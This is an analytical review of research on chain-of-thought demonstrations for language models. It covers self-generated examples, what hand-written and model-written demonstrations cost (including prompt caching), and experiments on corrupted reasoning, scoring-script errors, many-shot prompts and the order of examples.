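Integrated prompting scored highest in all ten comparisons. Decoupled examples barely changed the GSM8K scores. They helped more on MATH than the paper's summary of "marginal gains" suggests, where GPT-4.1 gained 4.2 points from decoupled examples and 6.2 points from integrated prompting.

Adding more examples didn't close the gap between integrated and decoupled prompting. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B scored 35.2, 38.9 and 38.2 percent with one, two and four examples using integrated prompting, and 33.6, 31.9 and 32.4 percent using decoupled prompting.

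Gwak and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. While answering the test question, Llama 3.1 8B gave more attention to the example under integrated prompting and more to the test question under decoupled prompting. The extra attention to the example appeared in the first 13 and last 9 of the model's 32 layers, with little difference in between. Gwak and colleagues take this as a sign that the model makes better use of an example it has just created. But position could explain much of the pattern, because the model attended more to whichever text was nearer in both cases. The example comes after the test question, right before the answer, in the integrated prompt, while the test question comes last in the decoupled prompt.

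### Why GPT-4.1 scored under 50 percent

GPT-4.1 scored only 48.8 percent in the experiments of Gwak and colleagues, even though it is a far stronger model than GPT-3.5, which solved 73.4 percent of GSM8K with the step-by-step instruction in the SEC experiments. The score is low because the prompts, which Gwak and colleagues include in their appendix, instruct the model to give only the answer, "without any solution". The created problems also consist of just a question and a final answer, so the main experiment contains no chains of thought. They were left out deliberately, to keep step-by-step reasoning from obscuring the effect of creating problems.

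It changes what the results can support. A model that has to answer at once can do no working on the page, and creating a problem is its only chance to write anything before it commits to a number. Part of the integrated gain may come from this extra room. Three of the paper's own controls point that way:

- Random text: when Llama 3.3 70B wrote 50 random letters in place of a problem, it scored 33.8 percent on GSM8K, against 32.7 for zero-shot and 35.2 for integrated prompting. These gaps are close to the sampling error of about 1.3 points.
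- Copying: when the model first repeated the supplied example in its response, GPT-4o's score on MATH rose from 32.6 to 35.9 percent, against 37.9 for integrated prompting. Gemini's rose from 36.3 to 37.8, against 38.4. Copying an example involves no creation, but it recovered about two thirds of the gap.
- Explaining: when Llama 3.3 70B also stated why it had created each problem, its GSM8K scores rose to 45.5 percent for integrated prompting and 41.6 for decoupled. Both gains are much larger than the original gap of 1.6 points between the two methods.

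A further control supports the paper's view. Gwak and colleagues put the same examples GPT-4o created under integrated prompting into a decoupled prompt. This setup scored 52.2 percent on GSM8K and 33.7 percent on MATH, below the integrated scores of 54.6 and 37.9 percent. Better examples therefore don't explain the whole difference, although the examples were still in a different position.

When the models are allowed to reason, the differences on MATH mostly shrink. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4 percent with zero-shot prompting, 76.6 with integrated and 72.9 with decoupled, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 78.2, 79.1 and 78.7. The gains of about one point from integrated prompting are hard to distinguish from chance on 5,000 questions. Allowing Gemini to reason added 44 points to its zero-shot score, while having it create a problem had added 4.

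So the experiment is good evidence that writing a related problem helps a model that can't show its working, but only weak evidence about demonstrations that include reasoning. SEC's examples include reasoning, and they raised GPT-4's GSM8K score by 5.4 points even though the model read them in a separate prompt. In a transfer test by Qin and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo with relevant examples scored 71.5 percent on GSM8K in one response and 71.2 percent when the examples were moved to a new prompt. The move lowered the score by 1.7 points with "not applicable" problems and 3.1 points with random maths problems, so creating the examples in place may still help a little.

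### What the model can't supply

A model can only recall problems it can write and solve. Li and colleagues tested this with 200 additions of three-digit numbers in base 5, which are rare in ordinary text. GPT-3.5 scored 27.0 percent with supplied demonstrations that included reasoning and 24.0 percent with SEC. The gap is only six questions, so it is at most suggestive, but no prompt got the model above 28 percent. Weaker models had trouble even writing the examples. text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 often wrote one and then stopped following the format, and Li and colleagues found that SEC scored lower than supplied demonstrations on such models.

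The examples can also be too easy. On HumanEval, the same simple programming problem appeared among the first two examples for 17 of the 32 test problems that the researchers inspected, so the examples were hardly tailored to the question. When the number of examples rose from one to two, seven correct programs became wrong, and their average length fell from 23.1 to 12.5 lines. The simple examples seem to have led the model to write programs that were too simple for the task. Thirteen other programs went from wrong to right, but at three examples, 13 programs became wrong and only 3 became right.

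Mistakes in the generated examples also stay in the context when the model answers the real question. In analogical prompting, the model goes straight from its examples to the real question, so a script has no chance to remove a bad one. SEC uses two prompts, and a script could check the examples between them, but the script of Li and colleagues checks only the format and can add errors of its own. One GSM8K question asks when Jordan must start a cake to serve it at 5 pm. The model wrote five similar examples, including one about a lasagne that Samantha must start at 5:20. The script recorded this answer as 20 because it expects a whole number. In another example, the model itself made a mistake. It said to start a pizza at 7:05 instead of 6:45, although the pizza takes 45 minutes and has to be ready by 7:30. The model still worked out the right time for the cake, 2 pm.

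## What each method costs

Writing is only one of the costs of a set of demonstrations. Someone may also pay for checking, for correct answers to filter by, for the model calls that generate and select demonstrations, and for the extra text in every later prompt. For one task, a simple formula covers most of this:

total = k × h + g + N × k × L × p

- k is the number of demonstrations.
- h is the human cost of writing one.
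- g is the one-off cost of generating and checking them, including any labelled answers and any search.
- N is the number of questions the model will answer.
- L is the length of a demonstration in tokens.
- p is the price of an input token.

g is zero for hand-written demonstrations, and h is zero for fully generated ones. The last term is the same for both if they are equally long, because providers charge the same price for every input token. The formula leaves out the cost of the new question and the model's answer.

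### What people's time costs

Writing a reliable solution can take two people. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues hired freelancers, and then a data-labelling company, to write the problems and solutions. A second worker solved each problem again, and the team repaired or dropped any problem where the two answers differed. When the team then rechecked a subset, workers still disagreed on 1.7 percent of the problems.

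The closest figures for time and pay come from projects that paid people to write or check text for datasets. *LexPilot* (2026) collected Chinese legal consultations, *MRMR* (2025) collected questions for testing document search, and *KoBLEX* (2025) had legal experts revise and evaluate Korean questions and answers that GPT-4o had drafted. For *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!* (2025), workers extracted mathematical statements and their supporting rationales from textbooks. The hours and pay in each project imply these costs:

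| Work | Project | Minutes per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student drafts a consultation | *LexPilot* | 6 | $0.70 |
| Legal expert drafts an example consultation | *LexPilot* | 12 | $2.92 |
| Legal expert reviews a consultation | *LexPilot* | 1.1 | $0.28 |
| Annotator labels a question | *MRMR* | 10 | $1.17 |
| Second annotator validates it | *MRMR* | 4 | $0.47 |
| Legal expert revises or evaluates a generated answer | *KoBLEX* | 1.9 | $0.94 |
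| Worker extracts a statement and rationale | *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!* | – | $1.05 |

The second row assumes that two experts split 72 drafts. It is the closest match to hand-written demonstrations, because those drafts guided a model that then generated more. None of these people had to solve a hard problem first, though. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an expert's solution to a MATH problem costs about $10, assuming the expert solves five an hour at $50 an hour.

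Discarding some of the crowdworkers' answers raises the cost of each usable example. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several, at $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers kept only some of the answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33.

### What the model's work costs

If a script keeps only solutions with the right answer, the model may need several attempts per demonstration. Erol and colleagues call the expected price of one correct solution the cost-of-pass. It equals C/R, where C is the cost of an attempt and R is the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds a fifth of the time, each demonstration kept costs five cents on average. In this calculation, as in the script, a lucky guess counts as a success.

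Searching for the best combination adds many more calls, but these are cheap too. Shum and colleagues estimated that Automate-CoT's search would cost $4.70 on gpt-3.5-turbo, for 3,300 calls with about 750 input and 150 output tokens each. A table in the same appendix gives $6.60, and the main experiments ran for more rounds than the estimate was based on. The same calls would now cost about 50 cents on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

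Labelled answers can cost far more than the search. Automate-CoT uses up to 300 labelled answers per task for its pool, training and validation. At 93 cents per usable label, the rate for the pronoun task, 300 would cost about $280, compared with $40 for writing eight demonstrations at $5 each. Automate-CoT therefore saves money only when the labels already exist, as they do for standard benchmarks.

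Shum and colleagues also compared their search with fine-tuning, which needs no demonstrations in the prompt. They estimated that training gpt-3.5-turbo on 8,000 examples would cost $57.60. The fine-tuned model cost eight times as much per token as the ordinary one, so processing a 94-token question cost about as much as processing a 750-token prompt with demonstrations on the ordinary model. OpenAI has since closed fine-tuning to new users.

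### Eight demonstrations for each of ten tasks

Suppose someone needs eight demonstrations for each of ten tasks, or 80 in all. The example below uses Claude Sonnet 5.5, for which Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page lists $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. It also rests on four assumptions:

- Writing a demonstration takes ten minutes at $30 an hour, so h is $5. The experts for *KoBLEX* earned about that rate, and the annotators for *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), who wrote explanations, earned £22.59 an hour.
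- A demonstration has 100 tokens, close to what the 750-token prompts of Shum and colleagues imply.
- Generating one takes 100 input and 1,000 output tokens, including any thinking. All 80 then cost $0.82.
- Checking one costs $0.94, the *KoBLEX* figure, or $75 for all 80.

| Cost for all ten tasks | Hand-written | Generated, unchecked | Generated, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the demonstrations | $400 | $1 | $76 |
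| Total after 10,000 questions | $416 | $17 | $92 |
| Total after 1,000,000 questions | $2,000 | $1,601 | $1,676 |

The eight demonstrations add 800 tokens, or $0.0016, to each question. Generating and checking them costs $324 less than writing them by hand. The added tokens cost more than this saving after about 200,000 questions, or 20,000 per task. They exceed it after about 50,000 questions on Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens, and after about 4 million on Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10.

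Hand-written demonstrations don't become cheaper past that point, because they use the same number of tokens, but they can if the generated ones are longer. If the generated solutions ran to 150 tokens instead of 100, the extra text would use up the $324 after about 400,000 questions. Auto-CoT's limit on the length of a rationale therefore also saves money.

The saving depends most on the cost of each hand-written demonstration. At $10 each, the estimate for MATH problems, writing all 80 costs $800. If a textbook already contains suitable solutions, copying them for about $1 each costs little more than checking generated ones. For specialist science questions, Erol and colleagues put an expert's time at about $100 an hour. At half an hour each, 80 solutions would cost $4,000. Generation could save the most here, though an expert would also have to check the generated solutions.

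Researchers wrote fewer demonstrations than this example assumes. Most of the arithmetic tests shared one hand-written set, so the ten tests of Zhang and colleagues needed only 37 hand-written demonstrations, compared with 69 generated ones. At $5 per hand-written demonstration, Auto-CoT saved $185 in writing costs.

Prices also understate some of the model's cost. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* warns against treating a provider's price as the true cost of a model's labels, and notes that using a university's own computers would have cost more than the study spent.

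### What prompt caching changes

With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text. This suits demonstrations because they come first and stay the same from question to question. On Sonnet 5.5, storing the text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later read costs 5 percent of the normal price.

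With caching, the eight demonstrations cost $0.00008 per question, which lowers the totals after a million questions to about $480 for the hand-written set and $156 for the generated and checked one. The hand-written set then costs about three times as much as the other, compared with 19 percent more without caching, because cheaper tokens make the cost of writing the demonstrations a much larger share of the total.

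The discount applies only while the text is stored, and storage expires after five minutes by default, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide, though each use renews it for free. A task that receives one question an hour would incur the storage price every time, which is 25 percent more than the price without caching. Ten tasks with different demonstrations need ten separate stored prompts. The text must also match exactly, so a method that chooses or writes new demonstrations for each question gains little from caching.

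Providers also set a minimum length. The newest Claude models need 512 tokens, which 800 tokens of demonstrations easily exceed, but GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's later models need 1,024. A short prompt can therefore cost more than a long one. OpenAI gives a formula for when to lengthen a prompt to the minimum M. Over N requests, this is cheaper if the original length exceeds

M × (r + (w − r)/N)

where w and r are the prices of storing and reading, as multiples of the normal price. For GPT-6.1 Sol, w is 1.25 and r is 0.05, so over 1,000 requests the threshold is about 52 tokens. Eight demonstrations of 100 tokens cost $1.60 per thousand questions on this model, while eleven cost about $0.11. Writing the three extra demonstrations by hand would cost $15 and pay for itself after about 10,000 questions. They could still change the model's answers, so the longer prompt needs testing too.

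Batching lowers the cost further when answers aren't needed immediately. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a 50 percent discount for batched requests, which customers can combine with caching.

Methods that write new examples for every question need no human work, but they cost more per question because the model writes the examples as output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens on Sonnet 5.5. SEC writes its examples in one prompt and reads them in the next, so each example token costs six times the normal input price, or 120 times the cached price. If SEC wrote eight examples of 100 tokens, it would cost more than the generated and checked set after about 8,000 questions across the ten tasks.

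### Long reasoning in many-shot prompts

Demonstrations with reasoning can be far longer than 100 tokens. Chung and colleagues found that one geometry demonstration could be about 30 times as long as an example from BANKING77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages by purpose. A prompt can hold hundreds or thousands of the short examples but at most a few hundred worked solutions. They used at most 128 worked solutions, in prompts of up to 131,000 tokens.

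If a short example takes 30 tokens, a geometry demonstration takes about 900, and 128 of them take about 115,200. On Sonnet 5.5, this adds 23 cents to each question, or a little over one cent with caching. Writing the demonstrations by hand at $10 each would cost $1,280 for a single task, so prompts of this size usually depend on existing or model-written solutions. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* gave an early measurement: caching a 10,000-token many-shot prompt cut its cost by 86 percent and the wait for the first token by 31 percent.

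Extra demonstrations can also shorten the model's reasoning. When Chung and colleagues went from 16 to 128 demonstrations on geometry, Qwen3-14B wrote 24 percent fewer thinking tokens and its accuracy rose from 66.2 to 73.1 percent. If Sonnet 5.5 saved the same share, the 112 extra demonstrations would pay for themselves with caching if the model normally used more than about 4,200 thinking tokens per question. Without caching, the threshold would be 84,000 tokens, so the saving in thinking alone would rarely cover their cost.

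### What a person must still supply

| Method | A person supplies | One-off model work | Model work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Questions, reasoning and answers | None | One answer |
| Complexity-based | Solutions to the longest questions, unless the dataset has them | None | One answer |
| Active-Prompt | Up to 1,000 questions, and solutions to about eight | Up to 10,000 answers | One answer |
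| Auto-CoT | Questions without answers | About one solution per demonstration | One answer |
| COSP | Questions without answers | None | 14 answers, seven of them with demonstrations |
| Automate-CoT | Up to 300 labelled answers | At least 100 solutions, then about 3,300 calls | One answer |
| Reinforced ICL | Labelled answers | Several solutions per training question | One answer after a long prompt |
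| ECI2D | Labelled answers | A solution, a program and three tests per candidate | One answer |
| Synthetic prompting | Two to eight written examples | Up to about 4,000 outputs | One answer |
| Analogical prompting | An instruction | None | One long answer |
| SEC | An instruction | None | Examples, then an answer |

Methods that sample several answers and choose the most common one multiply the output cost of every question. Erol and colleagues found that these methods were rarely worth their cost when they improved accuracy only slightly.

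### Where the human effort goes

When a model writes the demonstrations, people spend their time checking them. In *LexPilot*, students took six minutes to draft a consultation, and experts took just over one minute to review it. In *MRMR*, annotators needed ten minutes to label a question and four to validate a label. Checking reasoning probably takes longer relative to writing it, since finding a false step in a proof is harder than judging whether a consultation is complete.

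Writing can be a small part of the work. *Memento No More* (2025) describes training AI agents with short hints from a person. Each hint took about 19 minutes, two of which went on writing it. Most of the rest went on reading a failed run and checking whether the hint fixed the mistake.

A model's explanation can speed up checking, but it may also bias the checker's judgment. The *MRMR* annotators saw an AI-written explanation beside each proposed answer they judged, along with a warning that the explanation might be wrong.

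Testing demonstrations can cost more than writing or checking them. Comparing two sets requires questions with known answers that weren't used to make either set. With 200 such questions and accuracy around 70 percent, a single score has a sampling error of about 3.2 points, too large to detect the one- or two-point gaps common between hand-written and generated demonstrations. At 93 cents per label, labeling 200 questions for each of ten tasks would cost about $1,870, more than four times the assumed price of writing all 80 demonstrations by hand.

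## What models take from demonstrations, and whether strong models need them

Writing, checking and testing demonstrations is worth the effort only if the model uses their content. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether models do so by deliberately corrupting the reasoning in demonstrations and measuring how much accuracy falls.

### Does the reasoning have to be right?

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, took the eight hand-written arithmetic demonstrations and rewrote every solution to make its reasoning invalid. Each still began with the facts in the question, and all but one ended with the correct answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained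 6 to get 39.

They also tried sound solutions with the steps out of order, and solutions to a different problem altogether, so that the question about chocolates came with working about the length of someone's hair. These are the scores of four models on 800 GSM8K questions (percent correct):

| Solutions in the demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
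| None, answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid logic | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Steps out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Solution to another problem | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

On text-davinci-002, demonstrations with valid solutions scored 33 points higher than the answers-only prompt, and demonstrations with invalid solutions scored 24 points higher. Pairing each question with a solution to a different problem did worse than giving no reasoning. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had already learned to reason in training, and that the demonstrations mainly showed it that the output should be a series of steps, in order, about the question asked.

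They went too far in suggesting that the valid and invalid prompts probably do not differ systematically. On 196 questions, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer, the valid one 134 times and the invalid one 62 times. A split that uneven would almost never happen by chance, so the bad logic lowered this model's accuracy somewhat.

The loss in accuracy was smaller for models that had learned more about the task in training, and was 3 points for text-davinci-003. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with extra training on step-by-step solutions to arithmetic problems, scored about 64 percent whatever its demonstrations contained.

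### Why shuffling did more damage

Accuracy fell much further when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the answers among the hand-written demonstrations, from 91.7 to 17 percent on MultiArith. The lower score is about half what the same model scored with answer-only demonstrations.

Each invalid solution by Wang and colleagues still arrives at the number it gives as the answer, so a model that imitates these solutions will work through its own question and report the result. The shuffled demonstrations instead follow sound steps with a number from some other problem. A model that imitates them may solve its question correctly and then report an unrelated number, and the scoring script checks only that number.

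Two results are harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the questions, which attached each solution to the wrong problem, and accuracy on MultiArith fell only to 73.8 percent. Wang and colleagues did nearly the same thing on GSM8K, in the last row of the table, and got 11.0 percent. In 15 of the 20 outputs they read, the model had drifted from the question, often to stock topics such as cats and dogs. GSM8K is harder than MultiArith, and the mismatched solutions came from different places. Zhang and colleagues used solutions to other questions in the same prompt, while Wang and colleagues took theirs from GSM8K's training data and changed the numbers at random. Neither team ran the other's version, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

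Mistakes can even help if the prompt labels them as mistakes. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo four demonstrations, each with a correct explanation and a second one headed "Wrong Explanation". A program made the wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers and names in the correct ones, so nobody had to write them. Accuracy rose from 69.2 to 79.0 percent on 500 GSM8K questions, and from 40.8 to 56.8 percent on Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that take several steps.

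The baseline was weak, though. In tests by Li and colleagues, another version of the same model had scored 73.4 percent on GSM8K with the step-by-step instruction and no examples. Chia and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning demonstrations scored below answer-only ones on SVAMP, ASDiv and StrategyQA. Some of the contrastive gain may therefore come from recovering accuracy that the ordinary demonstrations had lost.

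Demonstrations can also prepare a model for the kind of question it will get. *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (Zheng and Saparov, 2023) added typos, odd synonyms, repeated sentences or an intermediate result to test questions. Synonyms did the most harm, lowering gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 to 12 points. Putting the same kind of noise in all eight demonstration questions raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, excluding typos, where it did not help.

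### A fault in the scoring script

The models in these tests date from 2022 and 2023. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), Cheng, Pan and colleagues tested whether newer open models still benefit from reasoning demonstrations. They ran the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two Gemma 2 models and Ministral 8B on the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 questions) and MATH (5,000). Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command.

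Cheng and colleagues found that demonstrations seemed to help on GSM8K at first because of how the answers were scored. OpenCompass, the open-source testing program they used, took the last number in the output as the answer. If a model gives the correct answer, 18, in a box and then adds that this is the amount earned on each of 7 days, the program records 7 and marks the solution wrong. The hand-written demonstrations end with "The answer is" and a number, so a model that copies this ending rarely has a correct answer marked wrong in this way.

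Once the script read the number in the box instead, the zero-shot score rose above all the others. That first comparison unfairly favored zero-shot, because only the zero-shot outputs were scored with the corrected script. Cheng and colleagues corrected every score in their later experiments.

To see what the demonstrations contributed under the old script, they replaced parts of each demonstration with "xxx". Accuracy fell a little when they masked the questions, and further when they also masked the solutions but kept the final phrase with the answer. When they masked that phrase too, accuracy fell back to the zero-shot level. Demonstrations with only "xxx" and the closing phrase therefore kept part of the benefit, which is very unlikely to have come from reasoning.

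Kojima and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2022, when changing the closing phrase moved accuracy on the coin flip task by 41 points. Any comparison with a zero-shot baseline is suspect if the scoring script is written for a format that only the demonstrations show.

### Seven ways to choose, and better solutions

With the scoring fixed, Cheng and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations from the training data. One drew them at random, one took the questions most similar to the test question, and one was the complexity-based method of Fu and colleagues. The other four, Fast-Votek, DPP, MMR and EXPLORA, either look for varied sets, balance similarity against variety, or test whole subsets. On both tests, nearly every model did no better with demonstrations than zero-shot. Changing the number of examples didn't help much either. The largest gain over zero-shot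 was about 0.2 points, or roughly three questions, from complexity-based selection with four or six examples on GSM8K.

Demonstrations can change many answers while barely changing the score. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 183 GSM8K questions wrong with no demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same questions. The demonstrations corrected 92 wrong answers and made 91 right answers wrong. When this many answers change, chance alone could produce a gap of about one percentage point in either direction, so an experiment of this size can't rule out a small gain or loss.

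Some weaker models did gain significantly from demonstrations: Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and two older models with 7 billion, Llama 2 and the first Qwen. Two small but newer models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion, did best without any. Whether demonstrations help seems to depend more on how much step-by-step material a model saw in training than on its size. This would also explain why the gains that Wei and colleagues and Fu and colleagues measured in 2022 were real but don't carry over.

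The usual demonstrations may be too simple for these models. To test this, Cheng and colleagues used solutions from two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes at length. These generated demonstrations generally did better than the standard eight. In a few cases they also beat zero-shot prompting, such as when Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters was given six examples by Qwen2.5-Max on MATH. In the other cases, zero-shot prompting was close behind or ahead, and it adds no text to the prompt. For someone who has to use examples with a model like this, solutions by a stronger model look like a better choice than the standard set.

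Cheng and colleagues' last tests were meant to explain why the gains were so small. They replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. In most settings accuracy barely changed, and the largest model did as well with half the words replaced as with the full text. Qwen2.5 7B also gave the examples little attention weight.

From this they concluded that strong models tend to ignore the examples. The noise test supports this for the content of the reasoning, at least in school mathematics. The attention evidence is weaker, since the main illustration covers one head of the last layer on one question. A model that ignored its examples would also not change 183 answers when they appear. A more cautious reading is that the examples still change the model's output, but help about as often as they hurt.

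### Up to 128 worked solutions

Eight demonstrations may be too few to teach a capable model anything. Chung and colleagues tested up to 128 on GSM8K, subjects from MATH, and DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels. For comparison, they ran four classification tests, such as sorting bank customers' messages.

The ordinary models tested were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The reasoning models, which write a long passage of thinking before they answer, were two sizes of Qwen3, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1. On classification, the ordinary models improved steadily with more examples, but on reasoning tests their accuracy moved up and down and often fell, even for Llama 3.3 70B.

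The reasoning models mostly gained. Qwen3-14B's rise of about seven points on geometry, from 16 to 128 demonstrations, comes to about 33 more correct answers out of 479. The full scores are less even. This table gives Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with solutions from the datasets in their original order:

| Test | Model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
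| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| DetectiveQA | GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Qwen3-14B's whole gain on geometry came in the last step, from 64 to 128, and it lost three points on DetectiveQA over the range. GPT-5.2 gained nothing on geometry and about five points on DetectiveQA. The scores imply that DetectiveQA had 154 test questions, so GPT-5.2's gain there was eight questions.

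The rise from 66.2 to 73.1 shows that 128 examples are better than 16, but the results don't include a zero-shot score, so they don't show whether 128 are better than none.

Chung and colleagues also ran the 128-example prompts with thinking switched off. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 65.8 percent on geometry and from 91.3 to 88.1 percent on number theory, and stayed the same on DetectiveQA. They take this as a sign that thinking lets the model use the examples, but the evidence is weak, since switching off thinking would probably also lower accuracy if the prompt had no examples. Thinking doesn't always help when the prompt contains examples. On tasks about the characters in a string, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking switched off when the prompt contained one example, and that Gemma 4 31B did about equally well both ways.

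### Replacing every rationale with the same one

To test whether the models used the steps in the examples, Chung and colleagues kept every question and answer in the geometry prompts but gave every example the first one's rationale, so only the first example had a rationale that fitted its question.

| Model | Rationales | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Matching | 57.6 | 67.0 |
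| Qwen3-8B | One repeated | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Matching | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | One repeated | 67.0 | 70.6 |

With 16 examples, the replacement did not lower scores. With 128, it lowered the smaller model's score by 1.3 points and the larger model's by 2.5. Chung and colleagues call these drops clear and treat them as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures. The drops amount to 6 and 12 questions, and a single score on this test has a sampling error of about two points.

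Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points from the extra matching examples and 8.1 from the extra mismatched ones, so it kept most of its gain without the reasoning. Qwen3-14B kept about half. The smaller model's gain therefore came mostly from the questions and answers, the format or the length of the prompt.

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues created a similar mismatch by shuffling the rationales on MultiArith, and accuracy fell by more than half. This kind of mismatch has little effect on the newer models in a prompt with 16 examples.

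### A model's own solutions against the dataset's

In the next experiment, Chung and colleagues compared model-written solutions with those in the dataset, which for MATH are human-written. They had a model write ten solutions to each training question, then built one set of solutions with correct answers and another with wrong answers. The Qwen3 models made too few mistakes to fill a wrong set, so for them the second set used the first attempt at each question, whether or not it was right.

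In the main experiments, models consistently scored higher with their own solutions as examples than with the dataset's, and the set with only wrong answers also led to higher scores than the dataset's solutions. A rerun on a fresh sample averaged scores over five random orders of the examples. With its own wrong solutions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.6 to 36.1 percent on geometry, whatever the number of examples. With the dataset's solutions it averaged between 22.2 and 32.8 percent, and the standard deviation across orders was as high as eight points.

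Chung and colleagues' explanation is that a demonstration only helps if the model can follow it, and a model follows its own style best. But the zero-shot score is missing, and Llama might have scored about 36 percent with no examples at all. If so, its own solutions didn't help, and the dataset's solutions lowered its score. The scores of about 36 percent with both 16 and 90 examples would fit that.

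The rerun also included the Qwen3 models on number theory:

| Model | Source of the solutions | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dataset | 83.5 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Its own first attempts | 83.6 | 87.4 | 91.1 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 86.3 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dataset | 86.3 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Its own first attempts | 89.3 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 94.4 |

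In the main experiments, Qwen3-14B gained less from its own solutions than Qwen3-8B did. Chung and colleagues took this to mean that stronger models are better able to learn from someone else's reasoning. But in the rerun, the larger model gained 3.0 to 4.5 points and the smaller one at most 3.0. The drop is clearer among the ordinary models on geometry, where Llama 3.1 8B gained 12 points with 16 examples and Qwen2.5 14B gained under 3, although these two differ in more than ability.

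A model's own solutions don't always work better as demonstrations than a stronger model's. Qwen3-8B did better with 16 or 32 solutions by Qwen3-14B than with its own, but worse with 64 or 128. Cheng and colleagues, who used at most about eight examples, also found that a stronger model's solutions did better than the usual set. Using a stronger model's solutions therefore seems reasonable when the prompt is short.

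### Order

When Wei and colleagues shuffled eight arithmetic examples in 2022, accuracy hardly changed. Chung and colleagues found that on reasoning tests, accuracy varied more between random orders as they added examples, whereas in classification it varies less. They suspected that abrupt changes of topic between neighbouring examples caused this, and defined a measure of these changes.

An embedding model turns each demonstration, with its question, reasoning and answer, into a vector eᵢ. The prompt is then a path through these points, and the turn at point i is the angle between the step that arrives there and the step that leaves it:

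θᵢ = arccos[ (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (|eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁| |eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ|) ]

The angle θᵢ is 0 degrees if the path continues straight and 180 degrees if it doubles back. The curvature of an order is the sum of these angles. On three subjects from MATH with 128 examples, orders with less curvature tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.55, but this result comes from only five random orders of each set.

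Their method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for an order with little curvature. Trying every order of 128 examples is impossible, so it treats the problem like planning a short route through many cities. The cost of putting one example after another is the distance between them plus an estimate of how sharply the path would turn. For a control, the researchers built orders that also kept similar examples together but turned as sharply as possible. These are GPT-5.2's scores on geometry:

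| Order | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Smooth | 81.2 | 78.1 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| Smooth, other embedding model | 80.4 | 78.3 | 76.8 | 75.1 |
| Abrupt, other embedding model | 72.7 | 73.9 | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The smooth order added as much as 5.4 points. With 16 examples, the gap between the smooth and abrupt orders was 7.7 points, a large effect for rearranging the same text. With 128 it was 0.6 points, so for this model and test, order mattered less in a long prompt. On number theory, the smooth order was within half a point of the original except with 32 and 64 examples, where it led by 1.5 and 3.5 points. On DetectiveQA, its lead grew from nothing to 2.6 points, or four questions.

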